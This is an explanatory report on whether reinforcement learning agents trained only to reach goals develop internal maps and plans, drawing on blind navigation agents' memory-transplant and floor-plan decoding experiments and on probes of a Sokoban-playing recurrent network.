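# Do maps and plans emerge in reinforcement learning agents trained only to reach goals?

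## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act and rewarding it when it does well. Since about 2019, researchers have used it to produce agents that find their way through simulated buildings they have never entered. Many of these agents run on a general-purpose neural network with no component for mapping or route planning. Machine learning researchers are still debating whether such a network nonetheless comes to hold something like a map or make something like a plan. Psychologists have argued for most of a century over the similar question of whether a rat that knows its way through a maze has a mental map of it.

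The question became pressing for machines when Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) published *DD-PPO*, a paper named after the training method it introduced. They trained a simulated robot with a depth camera in scans of real buildings for 2.5 billion frames, one for each step the robot took. At one step per second, that is 80 years of experience, but the training took under three days on 64 graphics processors. In buildings absent from its training, the best agent reached its goal in 99.7% of validation episodes and 98.0% of test episodes, by routes close to the shortest possible. The network had no built-in map, and nobody could explain how it navigated without one. Four years later, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* that the mechanisms behind such performance "remain unknown".

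### Learning from reward, with a memory

At each step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, takes an action aₜ and gets a number, the reward rₜ. The rule that picks the action is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, meaning one attempt at the task, with later rewards counting for a little less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ is just below 1 (the DD-PPO agents used 0.99). The agent learns by trying actions, without being shown the right ones. Training then raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected.

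An environment is partially observable when the current observation leaves out something that affects what happens next. Draughts is fully observable, because a player who joins halfway through can see the whole position on the board. But a robot in a house sees only part of its surroundings. Its camera shows a wall and part of a doorway, two corridors may look identical, and the dead end it backed out of a minute ago is no longer in view. A policy that uses only the current observation fails in such an environment, because it has to treat the identical corridors alike even when the goal is to the left from one and to the right from the other.

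Memory gets around this. A recurrent policy keeps a list of numbers, the memory state hₜ, and updates it at every step from its previous value and the new observation:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

It then chooses the action from hₜ. The function f is a neural network whose connection weights are set by training. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and only h changes. The agent can therefore store knowledge in two places. The weights hold what it has learned about buildings in general, over all its training. The memory state h starts empty in each episode and holds what the agent has gathered about this particular building, so a map of a house the agent has never visited can only be in h. But the equation doesn't specify what h should contain, which could be a floor plan or just a count of recent left turns.

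Reinforcement learning methods differ in whether they learn a model that predicts the environment. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* defines a model-free method as one that learns a controller without learning a model, and a model-based method as one that learns a model and uses it to derive a controller. A model-based robot might learn that going forward from this doorway leads to the kitchen, and then combine many such facts to compute a route. A model-free method, such as DD-PPO, would just make the robot more inclined to go forward at doorways of this kind.

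The "model" here is a world model, a term whose use has recently broadened. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it applied to generative video models and learned simulators as well as to predictive models of dynamics. The narrower sense used by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) in *General agents contain world models* suits this question better. They define a world model as an approximation to the transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. A world model in this sense must contain enough information to predict what comes next, so knowing only where things are now is not enough.

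"Model-free" describes what designers built into an agent and what they trained it to do, not what its network learns. A model-free agent might still have learned a world model if having one helped it earn reward, and most of the dispute is about whether that happens.

### The navigation task and its score

The task behind the DD-PPO result is PointGoal navigation. Its standard form comes from *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), in which a working group recommended ways to make navigation experiments comparable. The agent starts somewhere in an unfamiliar building and must reach a location given as coordinates relative to its start, say 5 metres north and 10 metres east. It must also signal that it has arrived, because otherwise it could get credit for passing the goal by accident. The DD-PPO agents had four actions: go forward 0.25 metres,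 turn 10 degrees left, turn 10 degrees right, and stop. An episode counted as a success if the agent stopped within 0.2 metres of the goal.

Success alone says nothing about wandering, so the working group proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL. For N episodes,

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and pᵢ is the distance the agent travelled. The maximum in the denominator stops a score from rising above 1, which could otherwise happen when an agent halts a few centimetres short of the goal. Take three invented episodes:

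| Episode | Shortest path | Distance travelled | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 m | 10 m | stops at the goal | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| B | 12 m | 20 m | stops at the goal after a detour | 12/20 = 0.6 |
| C | 6 m | 5 m | stops a metre short | 0 |

The success rate is two in three, about 67%. The SPL is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0)/3, about 0.47. Episode C scores zero even though the agent got close to the goal. Papers usually report both success rate and SPL because an agent that always succeeds, but by routes about twice as long as necessary, would have a similar SPL.

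*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), which covers the related task of finding an object of a named kind, points out that SPL does not penalize turning on the spot. It adds that long routes leave more room for inefficiency than short ones, so scores from datasets with different path lengths are not comparable. A high SPL is still hard to achieve. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues thought 0.5 would be a good score in complex unseen buildings, and judged PointGoal navigation in cluttered, unexplored places to be beyond the systems of the time. A year later, the best DD-PPO agent scored 0.969 on validation and 0.948 on test.

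A map made during the episode can't easily explain such good performance. It can record only what the agent has passed or seen, and an agent that walks nearly the shortest path on its first visit has explored very little. The agent must be guessing well about rooms it has not looked into. Wijmans and colleagues suspected that their DD-PPO agent exploited regularities in how people lay out homes and offices. As an imperfect check, in their view, they trained an agent without a camera. It coped with short trips, where turning to face the goal and walking straight mostly works. On trips of 20 to 25 metres, however, its SPL was about 0.3, against 0.95 for the agent with a depth camera. This suggests that the agent relies heavily on the camera on long trips, but the comparison doesn't show whether the network turns what the camera shows into a map or simply reacts to it.

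### A map is one thing and a plan another

The idea of an inner map goes back to the American psychologist Edward Tolman. In the early twentieth century, behaviourists explained maze learning as a chain of responses, each set off by a stimulus. Tolman and his co-workers trained rats on a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and opened a fan of new paths, in what is known as the sunburst maze. More rats took the path pointing toward the food's old location than took any other, which is hard to explain as a chain of learned turns. In 1948 Tolman named the supposed inner representation the cognitive map. According to *A taxonomy of spatial navigation in mammals* (Vijayabaskaran, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the search for its physical basis led to the discovery in 1971 of place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and later of grid cells, which fire at many spots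 in a regular lattice.

The evidence for cognitive maps is less tidy than the textbook version suggests. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* notes that later findings were complicated, and that in 1996 Bennett called the concept no longer useful and Benhamou wanted to drop the assumption that mammals form such maps. What Tolman meant is also disputed. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore argues that reading Tolman's 1948 article through later cognitive psychology badly distorts it.

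The term "cognitive map" can also combine maps and plans, which are worth keeping apart, especially for machines. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, describe a cognitive map as roughly a world model of space, which lets an animal locate itself and construct navigation plans. In this report, a map is an internal spatial representation of an environment that supports routes the agent has not travelled, so a record of past turns is not enough. An agent plans when it chooses its present action by forming possible sequences of future actions and evaluating their predicted consequences. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also require that the plans influence what the agent then does.

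An agent could have a map or make plans without doing both. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a small grid, the agent sees the whole board at every step, so it can plan several pushes ahead without remembering any layout. A delivery robot could have a map without planning if it stored a perfect map of the building but always took whichever open direction pointed most nearly at the goal. It would walk into dead ends marked on its own map.

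Something close to that robot exists. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a network that earlier researchers had trained to predict the next turn in records of random taxi rides through Manhattan. They found that the network contained a faithful street map. From its internal activity, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also found a "goal compass", a representation of the direction of the destination that favours legal turns leading that way. When they removed the compass, the network still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. A network can follow such a compass without comparing future routes. Because this network was trained without reward, it isn't evidence about what reward produces, but it shows that knowing the streets and choosing among them can be separate parts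 of one system.

The separation also means that finding a map does not show whether an agent plans. Vijayabaskaran and colleagues observe that, in both animals and models, the same representation can feed different computations and produce different behaviour.

### What designers put in

Robotics engineers traditionally designed the mapper and the planner by hand. Simultaneous localisation and mapping builds a geometric map while tracking the robot's position on it, and motion planning searches a given geometric model for a collision-free path. In *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation*, Gupta, Tolani and colleagues (2017) grant that this split lets engineers develop each stage independently, but they describe two drawbacks. A purely geometric map contains only what the robot has observed, so the robot cannot guess that a hallway probably leads to another hallway. And if the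 mapper fails in a corridor with blank walls, the whole system fails, even though the robot only needed to keep going straight.

Their own design kept the two stages but made both out of trainable network parts. It updates its memory by the rule

fₜ = U(W(fₜ₋₁, eₜ), φ(Iₜ))

Here f is a grid representing the surroundings from above. W shifts the old grid to allow for egomotion eₜ, the robot's change of position and heading since the last step; φ estimates free space from the current image Iₜ; and U merges this estimate with the shifted grid. A planning module then searches the grid for a route. Like the recurrent update given earlier, this combines old memory with a new observation to produce new memory, but Gupta and colleagues decided beforehand that the memory would be laid out like a map and that a planner would read it.

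Others had long doubted that robots needed an explicit model of their surroundings. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action. Wijmans and colleagues recount that classical map-then-plan methods beat learned agents when Mishkin and colleagues trained the agents for 5 million steps. When Savva and colleagues raised the training to 75 million steps, the learned agents did better, including in unseen buildings. DD-PPO then extended training to more than thirty times that length.

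A network without a mapper still has inductive biases. An inductive bias is anything that favours one kind of solution over others, and it can enter through the architecture, the inputs, the training signal or the training data. The grid and planner of Gupta and colleagues are strong architectural biases. The DD-PPO agent has a standard recurrent network with no grid or planner, but its inputs, training signal and training data gave it helpful biases.

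Its inputs included a sensor that gave the agent's exact position and heading, relative to its start, at every step. The agent therefore didn't have to track its own position, which is half the work of classical mapping. An agent with this sensor and a colour camera reached a validation SPL of 0.929, while an agent with only the camera scored 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion.

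The training signal also helped. At each step the agent's reward was the reduction in its distance to the goal, minus a small time penalty. The simulator measured that distance along the shortest walkable path, which requires the true layout of the building. The agent never saw the layout and received no reward during testing, but throughout training it was penalized for every step toward a dead end and rewarded for every step toward the right door. Some designers go further and add an auxiliary loss, an extra training target such as predicting the agent's own position.

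Adding 90 scanned buildings to an initial 72 raised test SPL from 0.917 to 0.941. The variety of training buildings can also change the kind of solution a network finds. In their 2023 work on agents without sight, Wijmans and colleagues trained a network in one house with fixed coordinates. It memorised the shortest paths there and failed every episode in a new house.

There are four positions on the question. Wijmans and colleagues hold that maps emerge in the memory of a general-purpose recurrent network trained only with reward for reaching a goal. Bush and colleagues hold that planning emerges too, and that a model-free agent can learn to form, evaluate and act on plans. Richens and colleagues offer a proof that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, with a bounded rate of failure, must have learned a world model, whatever its architecture or training. The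 opposing view is that reward for reaching goals is not enough, because an agent can often earn it with a simpler strategy and will build a map or a plan only if something else in its design or training leads it to do so.

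## The case that maps emerge: navigating houses without sight

The best evidence that maps emerge comes from agents that cannot see. Wijmans and colleagues wanted to know how networks like DD-PPO's could navigate so well without a built-in map, but the DD-PPO agent itself is hard to draw conclusions from because it may just be reacting to what its camera shows. Zoologists have a similar problem with animals that find their way home. Homing pigeons get directional information from smells, and blind mole rats use the Earth's magnetic field, so they may not have needed a map. Experimenters can't easily remove all these aids from an animal, but they can choose what a simulated agent senses.

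The agents in this experiment trained without sight, hearing, smell or touch. Such an agent finds the walls of a house by walking into them, and once it moves on, it can't sense where they are. If it can still get around a house it has never been in before, whatever it has learned about that house must be in its memory.

### The agent and its training

At every step the agent received the goal's coordinates, its own position and its own heading, all relative to where it had started. It also received its previous action and its distance from the goal, capped at half a metre. The researchers added the capped distance because without it the agents did not learn to stop reliably. The paper calls these inputs egomotion, although knowing its exact position at every step helps the agent more than that word suggests.

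Without touch, the agent can detect a wall only by inference. Suppose it is 3 metres north of its start, facing north, and it tries to go forward. If the next reading still puts it 3 metres north, something is in the way. Neither reading reveals the wall on its own, so the agent has to remember the first one to notice the collision.

That memory was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a standard recurrent network from 1997. An LSTM carries two lists of numbers, h and c, from step to step. Learned gates control how much of c survives each step and how much new information enters it, which helps the network retain information over many steps. This LSTM had three layers of 512 units, with two numbers per unit, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Nothing in the design arranges those numbers in a grid or ties any of them to a place.

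The agents had the same four actions as in DD-PPO and the same kind of reward for progress toward the goal. They also received a bonus of 2.5 for stopping at the goal and a penalty of 0.001 per step. They trained for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned scenes. Their sensors and movements had no noise.

Wijmans and colleagues tested agents in 18 scenes that were absent from training, with 56 trips in each. The trips ranged from 1.2 to 30 metres. The shortest route was always at least 1.1 times as long as the straight line from start to goal, so an agent could not do well by just facing the goal and walking.

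### Reliable, but roundabout

The blind agents reached the goal on 95.1% of these 1,008 trips, about as often as agents that can see. Wijmans recalls in a Georgia Tech news article, *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory* (2023), that he at first suspected a flaw in the experiment.

Their routes were much less impressive. The blind agents' average SPL was 0.629, while the best sighted agents of the time, with colour and depth cameras, scored 0.84 on the same task. Excluding failures, which count as zero, the blind agents averaged about 0.66, roughly what an agent would score if every route were 50% longer than the shortest possible one.

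Much of the extra distance came from following walls, which a robot can do without knowing anything about the building. In the classic "Bug" algorithm, a robot heads straight for the goal until it hits an obstacle, then follows the obstacle's edge until it can head for the goal again. The algorithm's weakness is that it gives the robot no basis for choosing between left and right. AI-SCHOLAR's *Interesting Discovery*, a summary of the paper, describes three versions used for comparison. One always turned right, one always turned left, and the "clairvoyant" one turned whichever way would bring it closer to the goal.

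Even the clairvoyant Bug had an SPL of 0.46. The trained agents beat it by about 0.17 without that advice, so they cannot merely have rediscovered the Bug algorithm. But this does not show that they had a map, because houses resemble one another, and an agent that has practised in hundreds of them could have learned when to follow a wall and when to leave it. That knowledge would be in the network's weights and the same in every house. To find out what the agent had stored about a particular house, the researchers had to examine its memory state.

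### Collisions, and a thousand steps of history

They began with collisions, using a probe, which is a small model trained to estimate a chosen quantity from a network's frozen internal activity. Their probe used only a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers to detect whether the last action had ended in a collision. In houses new to the agent, it was right 98% of the time.

They then retrained the probe with a penalty that pushed it to use as few numbers as possible. Ten of the 3,072 were enough for 96% accuracy. When the researchers plotted these ten-number states in two dimensions, forward steps that hit something formed one cluster, unobstructed forward steps formed another, and turns formed two more. The network had learned to mark collisions clearly in a small part of its memory, although nobody had trained it to report them.

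A record of the last step is not a map, though. An agent might notice each collision, react to it and forget it. The next experiment therefore tested how far back the useful part of the memory goes. At each step t, the researchers discarded the agent's real memory and rebuilt it from only the last k observations:

(hᵢ, cᵢ) = LSTM(oᵢ, (hᵢ₋₁, cᵢ₋₁)) for t − k < i ≤ t, starting from zeros

The agent then chose its action from the rebuilt state. With k = 1 it had no history, and its success rate was close to zero. This makes sense because an agent cannot tell from its current position and heading alone that it has been pushing against the same wall for several steps.

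Performance kept rising with k until about 1,000 steps, half the maximum length of an episode. An agent covers 89 metres on average in that time, while the longest trip in the test was 30 metres by the shortest route. So events from hundreds of steps earlier, often in another part of the house, still affected the agent's performance.

The figure of 1,000 may be too high. The agents had trained with unlimited memory, so part of the loss may come from their never having experienced a shortened one. To check, the researchers trained new agents with a fixed memory limit from the start. At any given limit, these did better than agents whose memory had been cut after training, which suggests that the first test overstates the need for a long history. But even with a limit of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could train with, the new agents did worse than those with unlimited memory, so the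 agents do seem to need a long memory, though how long is uncertain.

### The memory transplant

A long memory could still hold something other than a map, such as a list of past turns. The central experiment tested whether the memory could be used to find a better route than the one the agent had taken.

An agent travels from a start S to a goal T in an unfamiliar house, bumping into walls and backing out of dead ends. When it arrives, the researchers copy the 3,072 numbers in its memory. They then place a second agent at S, give it those numbers as its starting memory, and send it to T. The second agent has the same senses and network design, and was trained the same way except that it practised starting trips with another agent's memory. Nothing from the second agent's training flows back to the first, so the first has no incentive to store information for the second. The house is new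 to both agents, so anything the second knows about it at the start must have come from the first agent's memory.

The second agent's SPL was 0.850, compared with 0.629 for the first. Wijmans and colleagues point out that this matches the best sighted agents and conclude that the memory is as valuable as vision. The comparison slightly favors the blind agent, which benefited from an earlier visit, while the sighted agents were seeing each house for the first time.

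Not all of the rise from 0.629 to 0.850 can be credited to the memory, because the two scores come from different sets of trips. When the first agent failed to reach the goal, there was no final memory to pass on, so the researchers dropped the trip from the second agent's test. This removed 50 of the 1,008 trips. Those 50 count as zeros in the first agent's average, and leaving them out raises it to about 0.66 without any memory transplant. The second agents were also trained separately and began each trip facing the same way the first agent faced at the end of its trip.

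The researchers therefore ran two controls under the same conditions. In one, the second agent started with a memory of all zeros. In the other, its memory came from an LSTM with random, untrained weights, which the researchers had fed the same sequence of positions and actions that the first agent took in along its path. If passing a path through any LSTM left a usable record of the house, the untrained network would have matched the trained one.

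The table gives the results and a measure of how much the second agent avoided the first agent's detours. The researchers took the average distance from points on the first agent's path to the nearest point on the second agent's path, then subtracted the same average measured from the second path to the first. If the first agent wandered into a side room and the second walked past it, the points in the side room are far from the second path, which raises the measure.

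| Starting memory of the second agent | SPL, S to T | Detours removed, S to T | Detours removed, T to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | about 0.72 | 0.21 m | 0.21 m |
| From an untrained network on the same path | about 0.72 | 0.23 m | 0.25 m |
| From the trained agent | 0.85 | 0.52 m | 0.51 m |

So the trained agent's memory raised SPL by about 0.13 and success by 4 percentage points. The remaining two fifths or so of the rise from 0.629 also appeared when the second agent started with nothing. A gain of 0.13 is still substantial, and the untrained network produced none of it. This means that the network learned to store the useful information while being rewarded only for reaching goals.

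The researchers also sent second agents from T back to S. A map should help equally in both directions, but a list of moves from S to T would be little help on the way back unless something reversed it. Second agents given the trained agent's memory did as well on the return trip as on the outward one, within the margin of error.

A map should let the second agent cross ground that the first agent never covered, whereas it could skip detours just by following the old path with the loops cut out. To look for such new routes, the researchers took the trips on which the first agent had been less efficient than average, and measured how far the second agent strayed from the old path. The average point on its route was 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's route on the way from S to T, and 0.55 metres on the way back. These averages include stretches where the two paths ran together,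 so some departures must have been larger. In one typical case, the first agent had gone along two sides of a room and the second cut across the middle.

Distances like these are weaker evidence than the SPL comparison. A second agent with an empty memory would also wander off the old path, and an agent that had learned what rooms are usually like could guess that the middle of one is clear. But the second agents with the trained memory were also much more efficient than the controls, so they were probably not leaving the old path at random. The memory, combined with what the second agent had learned about houses in general, helped it find routes that no agent had travelled. That meets the earlier definition of a map, at least for the second agent. The first agent may not use its own memory in this way, since only the second was trained specifically to do so.

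In a harder version, the researchers also cut off the second agent's position and heading readings, leaving it only the transplanted memory and its own past actions. It had to work out where it was by adding up its movements and allowing for any collisions. It often succeeded on trips of up to 5 metres. The return trip was easier, because an agent that has just arrived at T can make a fair start toward S by turning round and walking. This version needed extra help in training, including a reward for turning in the right direction, so it is further from learning by goal-reaching alone. Still, it suggests that the memory holds enough about distances and directions to guide a short trip without position or heading readings.

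Testing a memory by what a blind agent can do with it soon became a training method. *Learning with a Mole* (2023) gives a seeing agent's memory to a blind auxiliary agent and uses the blind agent's navigation as an auxiliary loss, so that the seeing agent learns to store what a navigator would need. Here the researchers train for a map-like memory, whereas in the original experiment it emerged without being a training objective.

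### Reading a floor plan from the memory

The transplant shows that the memory is useful, but not what it contains. So Wijmans and colleagues trained another network, a decoder, to turn the 3,072 numbers into a floor plan, a grid of 96 by 96 cells viewed from above, each marked as open floor or not. They asked for predictions only within 2.5 metres of places the agent had been. As in the transplant, the decoder's training had no effect on the agent, and the test houses were new to both the agent and the decoder.

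They scored each plan by intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the total area that either covers. A perfect match scores 100%. Plans decoded from the trained agent's memory averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans decoded from an untrained network that had followed the same path.

If the predicted region and the true one are the same size, a score of 32.5% means that they share about half their area, and a score of 12.5% means that they share a little over a fifth. So the trained memory contains much more readable information about the layout than the untrained one, but the decoded plan is rough, and some of the examples in the paper are badly wrong. Wijmans (2022) calls the plan "detailed" in *Emergence of Intelligent Navigation Behavior in Embodied Agents from Massive-Scale Simulation*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same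 research, but that seems too strong for an average of 32.5%.

Some details in the decoded maps can also come from the decoder rather than the agent's memory. When the agent had walked close to one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, making a corridor, even though the agent might never have touched the second wall. A decoder trained on hundreds of houses can learn that walls tend to come in pairs and fill in the missing one without any trace of it in the agent's memory. The researchers accept this point and describe the memory as necessary for such predictions but not sufficient. However, the untrained network's decoder had the same chance to learn about corridors and did far worse. When the researchers repeated the exercise on agents with depth cameras, the results were mixed, which seriously complicates any claim about navigation agents in general.

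### What the memory leaves out

A third kind of readout showed that the agent's memory held a fair record of its path. The researchers trained networks to take the memory at one moment and estimate the agent's position up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the estimates were off by 1.0 metre on average. To see how large the error would be from guessing, the researchers supplied a memory from a different trip, and the error rose to 3.2 metres.

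However, positions inside an excursion, a stretch of path that roughly forms a loop, were harder to recover from the memory than positions on the rest of the path. The researchers marked every excursion in 216 trips by hand. Excursions occurred on 62% of the trips, and an average one took 101 steps and covered about 8 metres.

The agent remembered the last tenth of each excursion better than the rest. AI-SCHOLAR suggests that the way out of a loop serves as a landmark that helps the agent avoid going in again. This is a guess, but it fits the reward. An agent gets no reward for knowing the inside of a useless side room but some for not going back there, so it has reason to remember only the door.

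This selectivity is evidence against the memory being a plain recording of the trip, which would keep loops as clear as everything else. It also means the memory is not a complete floor plan, which may partly explain why the decoded plans were so rough. The map decoder had to predict everything near the agent's path, including detours, so forgotten detours would lower its score. Selectivity also makes the transplant slightly harder to interpret. A second agent might skip a detour because it has a map and works out a better route, or because the detour has mostly faded from the memory it received.

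The readout networks were also used to predict the agent's future position. They did better than chance ten steps ahead. Further ahead they did no better than chance, and by one measure worse, because they made large errors whenever the agent was about to double back. Wijmans and colleagues think this is to be expected, since an agent that could foresee having to double back would not have gone that way. The success at ten steps is weak evidence of planning, because an agent following a wall will probably still be following it a moment later.

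### Is mapping the natural solution to navigation?

Earlier researchers had already found spatial representations in recurrent networks, but most had trained or designed the networks in ways that encouraged them. Several groups trained networks directly to track their own position from their movements, and found units that resembled grid cells. Others gave the network a memory designed for spatial information, or trained it in a single environment. The blind agents, by contrast, had an ordinary LSTM, were rewarded for reaching goals, and were tested in houses they had not seen in training.

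Biologists call it convergent evolution when unrelated species separately evolve the same mechanism. Some relatives of the jellyfish, for example, have camera-type eyes, as vertebrates do. The likely explanation in such cases is that the problem itself favours that solution. Wijmans and colleagues reason that if animals navigate with maps, and a network with no built-in leaning toward maps also comes to use them, then navigation may itself favour maps. Speaking informally to Georgia Tech, Wijmans said that mammals, insects and now AI agents all build maps.

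Part of this argument rests on evidence from animals, which is contested. The paper itself cites Cruse and Wehner (2011), who argue that insects need no cognitive map to navigate, and Cheung and colleagues (2014), who find no convincing evidence that honeybees have one. If insects navigate without maps, they are a counterexample, because the problem then has another good solution.

The argument also depends on the agents and animals sharing a mechanism, but the experiments compare only what their memories make possible. The researchers are careful to use "map" in a loose sense, for a spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. In the strict sense, proposed by O'Keefe and Nadel in 1978, an animal with a cognitive map can reach a goal from any starting point without being told where it is starting from. That definition also ties the map to a particular brain mechanism,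 the place cells of the hippocampus. The blind agents always know their position relative to the start. Nobody had looked for grid cells in them, and the researchers left that for future work.

A third difficulty is that the agents may have been biased toward maps. The untrained-network control is good evidence that the LSTM's structure doesn't produce a useful memory of a house by itself. It is weaker evidence on whether the exact position readings, or training in hundreds of different houses, encouraged maps. The number of houses may matter, since the agents trained in a single house only memorised its shortest paths.

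The study is thorough within its setting, and it won one of four outstanding paper awards at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations. But the setting is narrow, as Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge. Houses have flat floors, straight walls and predictable layouts, and it is unclear whether a drone flying through a large forest would come to store anything similar. The agents also moved with perfect precision, unlike real robots and animals, which slip and misjudge distances. And the agents lost their memory at the end of each episode, whereas an animal can spend its life in one territory.

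The most important gap is that the researchers did not work out how the network stores a layout in its 3,072 numbers, how it updates the layout after each bump, or how the layout affects the agent's next step. The only part of the mechanism they identified was a handful of units that register collisions.

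## The case that planning emerges: agents that solve Sokoban puzzles

Research on planning has explained more about how a network works inside than research on maps has. Several groups have analyzed the internals of one type of network, trained without a model or a planner to play the puzzle game Sokoban, and can now explain much of how it chooses a move.

### Why Sokoban rewards foresight

A Sokoban level in these experiments is an 8 by 8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right. When it walks into a box, it pushes the box one square in the same direction, if no wall or other box is in the way. It can't pull boxes. It solves the level by getting every box onto a target.

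Because the agent can't pull, it can't undo some of its pushes. A box in a corner stays there for good, since the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box in a narrow corridor may cut the agent off from part of the level. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the agent gets stuck.

The agent gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, loses a small amount at every step, and gets 10 points for finishing. If it pushes the nearest box onto the nearest target, it gets a point immediately but may block the way for the other boxes and miss the 10 points.

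Sokoban is also convenient for detecting plans because the agent always sees the whole board. If the agent's memory contains information about the future that is not obvious from the board, the network must have computed it.

### A network with time to compute

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Its network is called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is a grid, here with one cell for each square of the board, which suits it to spatial puzzles. In the version that most researchers have studied, each layer of the network stores 32 numbers per square. These numbers form 32 grids, called channels, each with one number for every square.

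The network updates each square by combining the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using small tables of weights, called kernels, that are the same everywhere on the board. Information can therefore move only one square per update, except through some board-wide summaries that each layer also receives.

This version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each action:

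sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

Here iₜ is the encoded picture of the board, s is the memory of all three layers, and f is one round of computation through them. The network thus makes nine layer updates per move, and its memory carries over to the next move. The designers let training determine how the network used those rounds, and the training method was a standard model-free one.

### Behaviour that looks like planning

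Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network because of how it works inside, even if it imitated a planner almost perfectly. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more time to think.

DRC did all three. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers restricted training to 10,000 levels, it did only 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had trained on. For a smaller DRC, with one layer and one round, the gap was 33.5 points. One would expect the larger network to memorise more, so its smaller gap suggests that it had learned a method that carries over to new levels.

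An agent can solve most ordinary levels without carrying a plan from one move to the next, so the 99% is less impressive than it looks. To sort levels by difficulty, the researchers trained a one-layer, one-round DRC and wiped its memory at every step, and it still solved about 95% of ordinary levels. They put levels that this network failed ten times in a "medium" set, and medium levels that a stronger network also failed in a "hard" set. Much of the later evidence comes from these two sets.

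Stronger evidence comes from a test in which researchers made a trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change during the wait, but the agent then solved about 5% more medium levels. An agent with an ordinary LSTM did not improve. A policy that only matched each board to a good move would not benefit from the extra time.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and got a similar gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. They also found that standing still helped by making the agent less greedy. On levels that it solved only with the extra time, it had otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

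None of this shows that the agent plans, in the sense of forming possible sequences of actions and evaluating them. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside a DRC to check whether it represents its future moves, whether those representations form and change as a plan would, and whether altering them redirects the agent.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store a plan as two labels on each square. One label gives the direction in which a box will next leave the square, and the other gives the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square. Either label can be "never". The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after an episode ended.

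They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the network's memory. The smallest probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for the square being labeled. It had 160 weights and was far too simple to solve the puzzle on its own. They also trained baseline probes on the raw board for comparison.

The table shows results for the network's second layer. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given label and rarely mislabels others that way. Each range covers the four directions.

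| What the probe reads | F1 for box pushes | F1 for the agent's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, one square | 0.91–0.93 | 0.82–0.83 |
| Raw board, one square | 0–0.31 | 0–0.23 |
| Memory, 3 by 3 squares | 0.93–0.94 | 0.86–0.87 |
| Raw board, 3 by 3 squares | 0.40–0.42 | 0.33–0.35 |

The one-square comparison favours the memory probes, because a single square of the board provides almost no information, while the memory at that square already contains information from elsewhere. The 3 by 3 baseline is fairer, and the memory probes still score more than twice as high. They improve little when given the neighbouring squares as well, which suggests that the network stores each label at the square it refers to.

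The researchers also tested a rival idea, that the network stores its plan as a timed list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. They used probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later from a layer's entire memory. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the smallest ones, but did only somewhat better than probes reading the raw board. So the plan is more like arrows drawn on the board's squares than a timed list. Where two routes cross, the arrows alone may not show which one the agent will follow first.

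Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar probe on hard levels, where it had an F1 of 0.86 for box pushes. Fifty steps before a box moved, the probe predicted the move at least 90% of the time. Readouts from the blind navigation agents did no better than chance much beyond ten steps. But looking ahead is easier in Sokoban, because the whole board is visible and nothing happens at random.

### Watching plans form and change

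Bush and colleagues decoded the arrows after each round of computation to see how routes formed. Short pieces of a route appeared next to boxes and targets. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until they met, and several could grow in the same round.

Routes also changed when following them would have caused a problem. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor to a target, but pushing it that way would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the next few rounds, a longer route replaced those arrows. In other levels, the routes for two boxes led to the same target until one of them switched to a different target. When the researchers added a wall partway through an episode, a new route formed around it.

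In one test, researchers removed the agent from the board. The network still formed routes between boxes and targets, although its training had included no such boards. In some of these levels the finished plan later faded, and nobody has explained why.

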